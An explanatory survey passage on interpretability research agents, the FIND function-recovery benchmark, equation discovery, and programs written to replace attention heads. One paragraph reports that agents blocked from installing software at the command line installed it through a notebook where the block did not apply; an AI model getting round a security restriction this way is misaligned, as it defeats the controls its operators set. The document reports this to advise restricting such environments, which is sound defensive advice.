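An agent's designers can give it a fixed set of experiments, let it write any code, or do some of both. MAIA can combine its tools in any way Python allows, but none of those tools removes a neuron or patches its activation. Fixed tools are easy to check because a person can test each one once, before any agent uses it, but they limit what an agent can discover. For instance, an agent that could only collect top examples, ablate and patch could not have fit the number helix.

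Letting the agent write any code removes that limit but leads to more mistakes. Depending on the language model, between 52% and 93% of HyVE's code calls ran without an error. Many of the failures were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape or incorrect use of the helper functions. In others, the agent miscounted positions because the model's input begins with a special marker that shifts every letter by one.

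If the agent miscounts a position, it may patch the neighbouring letter and get a plausible number, with no error message to show that something went wrong. Khan and colleagues suggest giving agents more restricted helper functions, which would make some of these mistakes impossible. The standard interventions are the obvious candidates, since every agent needs them and they are easy to get slightly wrong. The agent could still write its own code for new measurements.

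Designers also have to choose how much of the procedure to prescribe. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 circuits. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received the same information, but Claude Code had no required stages. It intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

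Even so, each agent described the whole task correctly in 76.7% of cases. Someone who checked only those answers would not have noticed that Claude Code had skipped the causal tests in more than half of its runs. Claude Code had the tools to run those tests, so the difference in testing came from HyVE's required validation stage.

### Why a notebook helps

Each time HyVE runs code, it starts a new Python process with the subject model loaded but without the agent's variables from earlier runs. If the agent recorded the MLP's outputs for 1,000 sequences in one run, it has to record them again before it can analyse them in the next. A notebook avoids this because its Python session stays open, keeping models, data and results in memory between steps.

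Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (October 2025) describes the company's experience with Scribe, an agent that works in a notebook. Goodfire says its biggest lesson from working with research agents was to give them direct access to a notebook. Most coding agents at the time ran code as complete scripts, so if a script spent several minutes loading a model and then failed on a trivial mistake, the agent had to start over. In a notebook, the agent could fix and rerun only the step that failed.

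Suppose a model takes three minutes to load, each experiment takes ten seconds, and the agent needs 12 attempts. The work takes 38 minutes with scripts that reload the model for each attempt, but five minutes in a notebook that keeps it loaded.

Scribe also receives text, error messages and images directly from the notebook, so it can look at a plot before deciding what to do next. Many coding tools could only edit a notebook file, so a person had to run it and report the results. Agents that wrote scripts tended to create a new file for every change, filling projects with files named things like "run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py". Scribe keeps each experiment in one notebook with a date and a descriptive title.

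In an open session, a result may depend on a variable from a step that the agent has since changed or deleted, in which case the saved notebook will not reproduce it. HyVE prevents this by starting a new process for every run, so each piece of code has to work by itself. An agent can explore in an open session and still guard against this problem by rerunning the finished notebook from top to bottom in a new session.

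Agents can also use notebooks to get around security rules. Goodfire saw agents try to install software from the command line, get blocked, and then install it through the notebook, where the block did not apply. Anyone who gives an agent a notebook needs to restrict the notebook too, for example by running it in an isolated environment.

In one early test, Goodfire gave Scribe a genomics model called Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder for it and the genome of the bacterium E. coli, and told it only to find interesting features related to known biology. Scribe found one that activates on the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Human researchers had already described the same feature in the Evo 2 paper, so the test shows that the agent can turn a vague request into a real finding, but not that it can find something new.

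Goodfire released its notebook software, Scribe, as open source with a set of practice tasks, for use with coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Goodfire first built Scribe as an assistant for a researcher to work alongside, and later made a version that runs experiments unsupervised. Several copies of that version can work on the same question. If they reach the same answer by different methods, that is a form of replication, though copies of one language model may overlook the same things.

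### What Silico added

In 2026 Goodfire turned its internal research agents into a commercial platform called Silico. The product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, describes an agent that plans and runs experiments in a workspace that a team can share. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam explained how Silico differs from a general coding agent.

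The biggest practical difference is scale. Silico includes the infrastructure to study and train models with more than a trillion parameters, which few research groups could set up themselves. Goodfire's researchers also wrote its prompts, tools and instructions by hand, to pass on their judgement about which experiments are worth running. Several agents divide a problem and check one another's findings before a person sees them. The user can then trace any result back to the code that produced it, or copy another user's public project and extend it in a different way.

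Silico's agents can work on one question for a day or two, whereas HyVE gets five code runs per stage. A Silico subscription costs $1,000 a month, which Balsam said pays for roughly five to ten autonomous experiments a week. The agents run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Balsam said that in a one-day hackathon, Goodfire staff used Silico to build a leading classifier for biological risks in protein models, and that one of them invented a method for finding features. These results suggest that skilled researchers can work much faster with such agents, but because experts steered the agents throughout, the results don't show how often Silico explains a component correctly when it works alone. Balsam also said that users find Silico's choice of experiments much better than other tools', a difference Goodfire hopes to measure.

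## Can an agent recover a function when the true formula is known?

Researchers can measure how often an agent is right only if they know the right answer, and nobody knows it for most components of real networks. They can avoid this problem by writing the functions themselves. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of this kind, with 2,275 functions. An agent could run each function on any inputs it chose but could not see the code. It then had to describe the function in words and, if the function worked on numbers or text, also write Python code that did the same thing.

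### The functions

A thousand of the functions take a number and return a number. Most are simple formulas, such as a straight line, a sine wave or an absolute value, with randomly chosen constants. About 15% add or multiply two formulas, and a similar share add random noise to the output. Others have a corrupted region, where the output is roughly the same whatever the input. In a further 15%, a small neural network trained to imitate the formula replaces it.

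Another thousand functions change a piece of text. One reverses it, for example, and another moves its last letter one place along the alphabet. About 70% combine two or more such steps.

The remaining 275 imitate parts of a language model. Of these, 200 act like neurons that respond to a subject, or to either of two subjects. To build them, the researchers prompted the open model Vicuna-13B to answer 1 if a word relates to the subject and 0 if it doesn't. The neuron's activation is the probability Vicuna gives to 1, divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0. A neuron for "plants and botany" should return a value near 1 for "garden" and near 0 for "car".

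The other 75 functions map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital. Fifty of them have an exception. For instance, one returns "undefined" for every country in South America. Vicuna got these facts right 91.2% of the time, so an agent would occasionally see an output that broke the rule it was trying to find.

### How FIND scored the answers

The researchers ran the agent's code and compared its outputs with the true ones. For functions of numbers, they calculated

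error = average of (f(x) − g(x))² ÷ average of f(x)²

where f is the true function, g is the agent's code and x ranges from −128 to 128. An error below 0.1 counted as a success. For functions of text, the code had to match the true function exactly on a set of ten test inputs.

A version of the language model Vicuna, trained for this task, scored the agent's written descriptions by answering ten multiple-choice questions per function. For each question, it was given the description and three input-output pairs, and had to pick the only pair that came from the function described. Guessing would score about 0.33. Given a correct description, the model picked the right pair at least 95% of the time, and its scores for the imitation neurons and relations closely tracked those of human judges.

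Schwettmann and colleagues had also tried asking GPT-4 to compare the agent's description directly with the true one, but GPT-4 was too lenient and treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same answer.

### How the 2023 models did

The agents ran on four language models:

| Model | Numbers, code | Text, code | Text, words | Neurons, words | Relations, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
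| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

GPT-4 was clearly the best, but its code passed for only a third of the numeric functions and under a quarter of the text functions. The researchers estimated that, overall, it failed to describe 48% of functions adequately. The Llama 2 models often invented outputs for functions they hadn't run. For example, Llama 2 reported that a neuron for journalism had returned 0.8 for "dog".

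An agent's score on text functions depends heavily on the test. Suppose a function changes "apple" to "applf" and then reverses it to give "flppa". The description "reverses the word" would probably be enough to tell "flppa" from two unrelated examples, but code that only reverses the word would return "elppa", which is wrong. The scores of 0.82 for descriptions and 0.23 for code could therefore come from an agent that usually gets the general idea but misses a step.

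Agents also had trouble finding the right inputs. They tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a neuron that responds to arachnids or to the New York Times. When the researchers gave GPT-4 ten words to start with, two of them related to the neuron's subject, its score on neurons rose from 0.56 to 0.89. A version that saw the outputs for those ten words but ran no experiments also scored 0.89, so the experiments did not improve the score on neurons. They did help with relations, where the agent scored 0.92 and the version without experiments scored 0.74.

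### Exceptions, corrupted regions and noise

GPT-4 almost never discovered the exceptions in the relation functions. It usually described a function with an exception much as it described the same function without one. Even so, scores were slightly higher for the functions with exceptions. The researchers attribute this to the multiple-choice test being too forgiving, since only two of its ten questions came from the part of the domain where the exception applies.

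The same kind of mistake can also have little effect on the code score. Suppose the true function is |x|, except that it returns 64 for every x between −10 and 10. An agent that overlooks the exception and writes |x| has an error of about 0.05, which is a pass, even though its instructions explicitly include looking for such an interval.

A full transcript that the researchers published shows a more surprising failure. The true function was

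f(x) = 5.2 − 4.5 tanh(2π(x − 5.7)/5.9)

which stays at 9.7 for low values of x, drops steeply around x = 5.7, and stays at 0.7 after that. GPT-4 investigated it sensibly. It tried widely spaced inputs, saw that the output changed somewhere between −50 and 50, and then tested every whole number in that range. The results clearly showed the drop between 5 and 8. But its final code put the drop between −6 and 0, and its description mentioned "some noise" there, although the formula has none.

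At x = 0, the code returns 0.7, but the agent had measured 9.7 there in its first experiment. By the formula above, the error is still only about 0.04, because the function is flat almost everywhere and the code is right about the flat parts. Dividing by the variance of f, as many other benchmarks do, would raise the error to about 0.10, right at the threshold. The agent would have found the mistake if it had run its code on the inputs it had already tested.

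Noise also made the task harder to interpret. The instructions warned agents that outputs could be noisy, but the success rates do not measure whether an agent recognised noise or identified its type.

Schwettmann and colleagues describe FIND as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a network. An agent that cannot recover a sine wave from its inputs and outputs is unlikely to explain a neuron that computes one. Passing the test would not show that the agent can work with a real component, which it can also ablate and patch.

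### Finding equations since 2023

Most progress on this problem has come from symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. The program must find both the form of the formula and its constants. Older programs try huge numbers of expressions and keep the best. Newer ones have a language model propose expressions, often with a reason for each, and use ordinary numerical methods to fit the constants.

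In *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression* (2025), Song, Cai and colleagues tested one of the newer systems on 120 physics problems. It recovered 82.5% of the formulas from clean data and 71.7% when the noise was a tenth as large as the variation in the data. AI Feynman, a well-known older program, recovered 53.3% from the clean data and 0.8% from the noisy data. But the formulas come from physics textbooks, and a language model may recognise one from the names of its variables.

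*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of recall harder by rearranging some textbook equations to solve for a different variable and creating other equations by adding invented terms to familiar ones. The best system found the right form for 31.5% of the problems. The strongest language model tested was GPT-4o-mini, which is now very old.

The closest current equivalent of FIND is SciLaws-Bench, from *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), by Huang, Liu and colleagues. In half of the benchmark, the agent starts with no data and must choose a limited number of inputs to send to a simulator. The simulator follows a published scientific law with new terms added, and adds noise modelled on real measurements. The agent can use Python and has up to 30 turns.

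The best model on SciLaws-Bench, GPT-6, recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of the 118 problems, while GPT-4o-mini recovered none. These results aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 33% on FIND, because SciLaws-Bench is much harder. It requires every term of the law, whereas FIND accepted any code that came close.

Memory helped models recover the published part of each hidden law but not the part the researchers had added. When all fourteen models could write the published formula without seeing any data, they recovered that part of the law 92% of the time. When none of them could, they recovered it 61% of the time. They recovered the complete law 12% to 13% of the time in both cases. In the problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, every model found the published formula but none found the addition.

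Agents still make the mistake that GPT-4 made with the tanh function. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined failed runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model. On a set of altered physical laws, the agent's most common problem was making claims its own data did not support. On a set of chemical reactions, the most common problem was considering too few kinds of explanation. In about a quarter of failures on each set, the agent noticed evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

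*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-4o. When the model could only read examples, it stopped improving after about ten, while a statistical method kept improving. Most of its failures on equations came from ignoring information in the examples. On short programs, its guesses were usually too complicated.

### Why a close fit does not prove the formula

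Recent systems score highly on some equation-finding benchmarks, but an equation can easily make accurate predictions without having the right form. In *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026), by Li, Zhang and colleagues, a small open model solved 79.1% of the LLM-SRBench problems with invented terms. A problem counted as solved if the equation's predictions were within 1% of the true value on every test point. On the same problems, *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that several methods each found the right form less than 10% of the time. The two papers tested different systems, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

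Suppose that a component computes sin x, and an agent measures it only between −1 and 1. The agent proposes x − x³/6:

| x | sin x | x − x³/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.141 | −1.5 |
| 5 | −0.96 | −15.8 |

For inputs between −1 and 1, the cubic and sin x never differ by more than 0.01, and the R² of the fit is 0.99998. Nothing in the agent's data suggests a problem. But over all inputs, sin x keeps oscillating between −1 and 1, while the cubic has no upper or lower limit. A researcher who trusted the cubic would conclude that the component responds more and more strongly as inputs grow, and would miss its most important property, that it is periodic.

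Over a short enough range, a polynomial can approximate almost any smooth function, not just sine. In *MOSAIC-SR*, Zheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a polynomial that fits an exponential law almost perfectly over a narrow range. They therefore give each equation one score for fit and another for algebraic equivalence to the true equation.

Huang and colleagues found the same gap in scientific data. On a problem from nuclear physics, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance, a sharp peak in the response, that does not exist. When two models' formulas for a problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was more consistent with known science only 53.6% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% expected by chance.

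### How to tell rival formulas apart

A single measurement at x = 5, outside the fitted range, rules out the cubic. An agent that can choose its own inputs should always run this kind of test. It can set aside a region at the start and keep it out of the fit.

If a formula for a network component fails outside the range of inputs used to find it, the formula may be wrong, or the component may really behave differently there. If the number helix failed at 250, for example, it could still be right below 100. The agent should report the range in which its formula holds and check that the network could plausibly receive the inputs being tested.

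**Prefer shorter formulas.** Li and colleagues choose between candidate equations with a standard formula, the Bayesian information criterion. The lowest score wins:

score = n log(mean squared error) + k log n

Here n is the number of measurements and k is the number of symbols in the equation, counting each operation, variable and constant. By this count, sin x has two symbols and x − x³/6 has seven. With 100 measurements, the cubic would need a mean squared error at least 21% lower than sine's to rank above it, so sine ranks higher if noise hides the small difference between them.

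This rule helps only if the data can distinguish the candidates. Between −0.1 and 0.1, sin x differs from x by less than 0.0002, so with any realistic amount of noise the rule would choose x, which is shorter than sin x but wrong. The result also depends on which operations the program may use. If they exclude sine, the best available answer may be a long polynomial.

Li and colleagues handled missing operations by letting GPT-5.5 write new tools whenever the existing ones could not solve a problem. The finished tool library accounted for most of their system's success, and the system's small model solved almost nothing without tools.

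The agent can write down two or more formulas that fit the data, calculate where their predictions differ most, and measure there. At x = 1, sin x and the cubic differ by 0.008. If each measurement had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent would need about 600 measurements at that point to separate them by two standard errors. At x = 5, the formulas differ by almost 15, so one measurement would be enough.

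Agents often have a good formula and submit a worse one. In SciLaws-Bench, Huang and colleagues found that weaker models came up with formulas about as good as those of the leading models, but chose badly among their own. They also asked GPT-5.4-mini to pick the best of five finished formulas. In 60% of cases, another of the five was at least as good as its pick on both fit and scientific validity, and better on one of them.

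The system that Yu and colleagues designed makes the agent do this comparison. It keeps a record of every hypothesis and, after each experiment, checks all of them against all the data so far. When the agent needs a new hypothesis, it must propose four and choose one. Before submitting an answer, it must also review the whole record, including the evidence against the hypothesis it favours. The system raised accuracy by up to about a fifth over the best alternative on the chemistry problems and the altered physical laws. GPT-4 needed this check against old data for the tanh function, and the check takes very little extra work because it requires no new experiments.

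### From test functions to curves in real models

*Weights to Code* (2026) comes closest to applying equation finding to the inside of a transformer. Its transformer was designed to be easy to interpret, with MLP modules that each take a few numbers and return one. PySR, an established symbolic regression program, recovered exact formulas for these modules, such as 2u₁ + u₂. The researchers could then substitute each formula into the next to turn the network into a short piece of algebra. The study did not use a language-model agent, and the components of an ordinary transformer are much more complicated.

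There appears to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 of an agent fitting an equation to a curved representation in a real language model. Researchers fitted the number helix themselves. Whether an agent could do the same is untested, and success on benchmarks like SciLaws-Bench is only weak evidence that it could.

The benchmarks leave out much of the difficulty of studying a model's activations. In the benchmarks, the agent knows what the variables are and has to predict a single number. An agent studying activations gets a vector of several thousand numbers and first has to work out which quantity the curve represents. Anthropic's team lost time on this step when it studied line breaks. The agent would also have to choose which directions to plot, and then test by intervention whether the model uses the curve.

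A fair test would also need a formula that the agent has not read about. Current models may well have seen the helix formula in their training data, so it would be hard to tell whether an agent had discovered it or remembered it. Huang and colleagues solved this problem for scientific laws by adding new terms to them. Researchers could do something similar by training a small model on a task with an unusual period, so that the correct formula differs from any published one.

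## Can programs written by a language model replace attention heads?

Anyone writing a program to predict an attention head's pattern knows from the start that it should take in a text and return a grid of weights, whereas an agent that fits an equation to a curve in activation space first has to work out what the curve measures. Researchers can test the program by putting its grid into the running model in place of the real one and seeing whether the model still works. In 2026, a language model wrote such programs for every attention head in four transformers.

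### Earlier attempts to write components as programs

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) described neurons with logical expressions such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The best single label for one neuron in an image model was "bullring". A longer expression added baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, so the neuron was detecting most kinds of sports ground. Allowing up to ten concepts per expression raised the average overlap between explanation and neuron from 0.059 to 0.099, where 1 is a perfect match, so even the longer expressions left most of the neurons' behaviour unexplained.

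Other researchers have used RASP, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. One of their examples is the running fraction of "x", the same task on which HyVE misdescribed an attention head:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
earlier = select(indices, indices, <=)
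fraction = aggregate(earlier, is_x)
```

An MLP carries out the first line, and an attention head carries out the other two. The `select` instruction marks which positions to read, in this case the current one and all earlier ones, and `aggregate` averages the values at those positions. In an attention head, the query and key matrices implement `select`, and the value and output matrices implement `aggregate`.

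Going from weights back to code is harder. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to recover RASP programs from compiled weights. It reproduced over 30% of them exactly, and over 70% of its programs did the same thing as the original. But compiled weights are much tidier than weights from ordinary training.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) took small transformers trained in the ordinary way and translated each into a very large equivalent program. They then removed every part of the program that had no causal effect on the output. They counted a short program as faithful if it matched all of the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. The method often succeeded on models that could handle inputs longer than those in their training data, and failed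 on models that could not.

*Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) instead trained transformers of a special design that convert directly into readable code. It reports that these models had trouble learning on longer inputs and the resulting programs could still be complicated. None of these studies produced programs for the heads of an ordinary language model.

### How Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the programs

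In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tested whether programs written by a language model can replace attention heads in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have a total of 1,664 heads. They ran each model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and recorded every head's attention patterns. For each head, they kept the largest 2.5% of the attention weights, listed them as pairs of tokens, and put the list into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.

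Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote several Python functions that take a text and return a predicted attention pattern. They could use NumPy for arithmetic, and spaCy and NLTK for grammatical analysis. Here is an invented example for a head that attends to the most recent comma:

```
def attention(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    for i in range(n):
        commas = [j for j in range(i) if tokens[j] == ","]
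        target = commas[-1] if commas else 0
        A[i, target] = 1
    return A
```

Each row's weights have to add up to 1, so the program needs a default for tokens with no comma before them, and here it uses the first token.

The researchers ran the functions, gave a score of zero to any that failed, and compared the rest with the real patterns. Claude then saw the texts on which the best function had done best and worst, and revised the function once. Whichever of the two versions scored higher on held-out text became the head's program. The process used fewer than 4,000 candidate programs and cost about $150, or nine cents per head. Few people would read all 1,664 finished programs, but a reviewer could check a sample.

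Claude had much less freedom in this process than an interpretability agent has. It could not choose new texts or intervene on a head, and it got only one chance to learn from its mistakes.

The 2.5% cut-off also hides much of a head's attention pattern from Claude. In a 100-token text, a head in a model like GPT-2 has 5,050 attention weights, because each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The largest 2.5% come to 126 weights. If the head always puts 85% of its attention on the first token, 100 of those 126 weights show only that, and Claude learns very little about the other 15%.

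### The intersection-over-union score

To measure how closely a program's pattern matches the real one, Hayes and colleagues use intersection over union (IoU). For each pair of tokens, they take the smaller of the real and predicted weights, and separately the larger. The score is the sum of the smaller weights divided by the sum of the larger ones:

IoU = Σ min(real, predicted) ÷ Σ max(real, predicted)

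Consider a token that gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three positions, and a program that predicts 1, 0 and 0:

| Position | Real | Predicted | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The score is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. This may seem harsh for a program that found the right main target, but the program did put 30% of the attention in the wrong place. When every row adds up to 1, the score depends only on that misplaced share, d:

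IoU = (1 − d) ÷ (1 + d)

A score of 0.79 therefore means that about 12% of the attention is in the wrong place, and a score of 0.4 means about 43%.

A simple program can also score well easily under this formula. If a head puts 85% of its attention on the first token, a one-line program that assigns all attention to that token scores 0.85/1.15, or 0.74, without using any of the words in the text.

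### How well the programs fit

The average score of each head's best program was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. BERT scored lower, perhaps because each token can attend to tokens both before and after it, which gives it more places to attend to. In all four models, the best programs scored well above simple baselines such as attending to a random token or spreading attention evenly.

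These averages are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. An appendix gives 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama. It also describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate and less convincing than GPT-2's, although the main text gives Llama-3B the highest average.

A head's "best" program was the one in the whole library that scored highest on that head. Claude had written that program for a different head in all but six of GPT-2's 144 cases and all but one of TinyLlama's 704. Using the best program instead of the one written for the head raised the average score by 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.39 in TinyLlama. TinyLlama's heads must therefore have averaged only about 0.28 to 0.35 with the programs written for them, depending on which of the paper's averages is right.

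Claude was therefore usually poor at explaining the particular head whose data it saw. The method that worked was to write many plausible programs and then search them for the closest match. This kind of search is legitimate, and if one program fits fifty heads, those heads may do similar things. But a program matched this way was written for a different head, and Claude's comments in it describe that head. Some of the hundreds of programs will also fit well by luck, so the chosen program needs a final score on text that wasn't used to choose it.

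Many of the successful programs were simple. Programs that mainly attend to the first token fitted a large share of GPT-2's heads, and nearly all of Llama-3B's heads matched one of a few recurring types. Hayes and colleagues note that heads of the same type can still behave differently on other tokens. In every model, a substantial number of heads scored below 40% even with their best program.

### Replacing the heads

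To find out whether the programs also preserve what the heads do, the researchers put the programs' patterns into the running models, starting with the heads that had the highest scores. They measured the damage with perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the correct next token)

Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity on TinyStories by as little as 16% on average, which means the typical probability the model gives to the correct token fell by about 14%. Replacing heads with higher IoU scores generally did less damage, so the score is some evidence of a program's causal accuracy.

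The study included two controls. In the wrong-category control, each head received a program of a different type from its own, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads replaced. In the zero-ablation control, the researchers deleted the same heads in the same order. Deletion did more damage than the programs at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, deletion and replacement were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced, after which the programs did less damage.

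The wrong-category result shows only that a program has to be of roughly the right type. A head that attends to the first token usually adds little to the residual stream, but a program from the wrong category makes it copy information from other words, which later layers then take as input. Testing whether the details of the program matter would require swapping in another program of the same type.

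Hayes and colleagues also tested the altered models on six multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag, PIQA, SciQ, ARC-Easy, Social IQA and COPA. These cover science, common sense, and cause and effect, so they are very different from the stories Claude had seen. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did not significantly reduce accuracy, and the researchers conclude that their method almost completely captures what those heads do.

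That conclusion is too strong. Deleting the heads gave nearly the same accuracy as replacing them with programs until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. If deleting a head doesn't change a benchmark result, that result can't show that a program captured what the head does. The results beyond those points are better evidence, because there the programs did better than deletion on the benchmarks too.

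### Why deleting a head can cost so little

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, even when it has nothing useful to read. In that case, many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which is often a special marker with no meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The vector that a head copies from it is usually small, so the head adds little to the residual stream.

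This explains how a program can get a good score and still have the same effect as deletion. Say a head gives a weight of 0.85 to the first token and 0.15 to "cat". To keep the arithmetic simple, treat what it copies as a single number, 0 from the first token and 10 from "cat":

| | Weight on first token | Weight on "cat" | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real head | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Program | 1 | 0 | 0 |
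| Deleted head | – | – | 0 |

The program scores 0.74 but loses everything the head contributed. A score that accounted for the size of what the head copies from each token would expose this failure.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, deleted sink heads to make models smaller. They first removed one head at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and found that removing the heads that attended most to the first token consistently had little effect on accuracy. Pruning 12.5% of Gemma-3-4B in this way lowered its average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks only from 64.8% to 64.1%.

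Their results also show that a model's multiple-choice accuracy can stay roughly the same even when the model has become much worse at predicting text. At a pruning ratio of 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, while its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55.

However, not all sink heads are disposable. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that heads with similarly high attention to the first token had opposite effects on performance when researchers removed them. The vectors at the first token were small but still carried useful information. A program that attends to the first token may therefore be accurate for two heads that do different things.

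### Would a fixed pattern do as well?

The programs' advantage over deletion shows that they preserve something useful about where the heads attend, but they may not need to use the text's content to do so. A head might attend mostly to nearby tokens whatever the words are, and its average attention pattern could then replace it just as well as a program could. Hayes and colleagues did not compare their programs with average patterns, which other researchers have shown can work surprisingly well.

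In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced attention patterns in six models of the BERT family with each head's average over many texts, so the patterns no longer depended on the input. Replacing half of the patterns caused little or no loss on most tasks. When they replaced every pattern in RoBERTa-base, its score for recognising names fell only from 0.92 to 0.89. Setting the patterns to zero, which amounts to deleting the heads, lowered it to 0.57. However, the team trained a new classifier on top of each altered model, which could have made up for some of the damage. Stronger models also lost more, so the result may not carry over to current ones.

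Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, ran a similar test on a language model about the size of GPT-2 small. They took the quarter of heads whose attention patterns varied least between texts and replaced those patterns with fixed ones. This raised perplexity by about 8% when done after training, but raised final perplexity by only about 0.8% when done halfway through training, because the rest of the model had time to adapt.

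Hayes and colleagues also changed models that were already trained, so 8% is the closer comparison with their 16%. This makes the 16% rise weak evidence that the programs have captured how heads respond to particular words. The comparison does not prove that fixed patterns are better, because the two studies used different models, texts and ways of choosing heads.

Fixed patterns can also be easy to read. Li and colleagues describe each one with two curves:

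weight from token i to token j ∝ exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j))

Here α depends on the position of the token being read, and ρ on how far back it is. In a sink head, α peaks at the first position, and in a previous-token head, ρ peaks at a distance of one. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the two curves need 8,192 numbers, while the full average needs more than eight million. Replacing the full average with the curves changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%.

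The two curves would be a good baseline for any program meant to explain a head. If a program that looks for nouns or commas does no better than the curves on new text, there is no reason to believe the part of its explanation about nouns or commas.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Even a perfect program of this kind explains only where a head attends, not what it copies. The program corresponds to `select` in the RASP example, while the model's own value and output matrices still perform the role of `aggregate`. For example, two heads could both attend to the previous noun, with one copying its meaning and the other copying whether it is plural, and the same program would get a perfect score on both.

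For some heads, the program would cover the more interesting half of the behavior, which is where the head attends. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's tool for studying attention heads on Claude Haiku 3.5. One head matched words that rhyme, attending from "gleam" at the end of a line of poetry to the line break after "dream". It then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would, so only its attention pattern was unusual.

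A program could go wrong in describing another head from the same study. This head helps measure line width, but it also connects the pieces of long words and years. The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. When the researchers tried the years one by one, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, but a programmer would naturally apply the rule to every year from 1000 to 1999. Children's stories rarely mention specific years, so programs based on TinyStories would probably miss this behaviour altogether.

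Some attention patterns also depend on information that is not in the words the head attends from and to. In a passage about Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of "a". When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A program that reads only the text would have to reproduce the earlier head's computation to predict this head's attention.

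Rules can describe both where a head attends and how it affects the output. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted such rules from the weights of GPT-2 small without using a language model to write them. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely, but Montreal has the opposite effect. For each rule, they calculated how strongly the two words attract attention and how much the copied information raises or lowers an output feature.

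About 100 rules were enough to predict fairly well when most of the features would be active, though the rules did worse in later layers. The test was easy because it used only the strongest activations and cases with no activation. Even so, the rules revealed exceptions like Montreal, which are easy to miss in a list of texts that strongly activate a feature.

A stricter causal test would replace a head's value and output matrices as well as its attention pattern. Lindner and colleagues suggested in 2023 that Tracr could be used to compile an explanation into weights, which would then replace the original component in the trained model. The explanation would have to specify what the head copies as well as which tokens it attends to, because the model's own matrices would no longer supply that information.

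## How often do agents identify what each part of a known circuit does?

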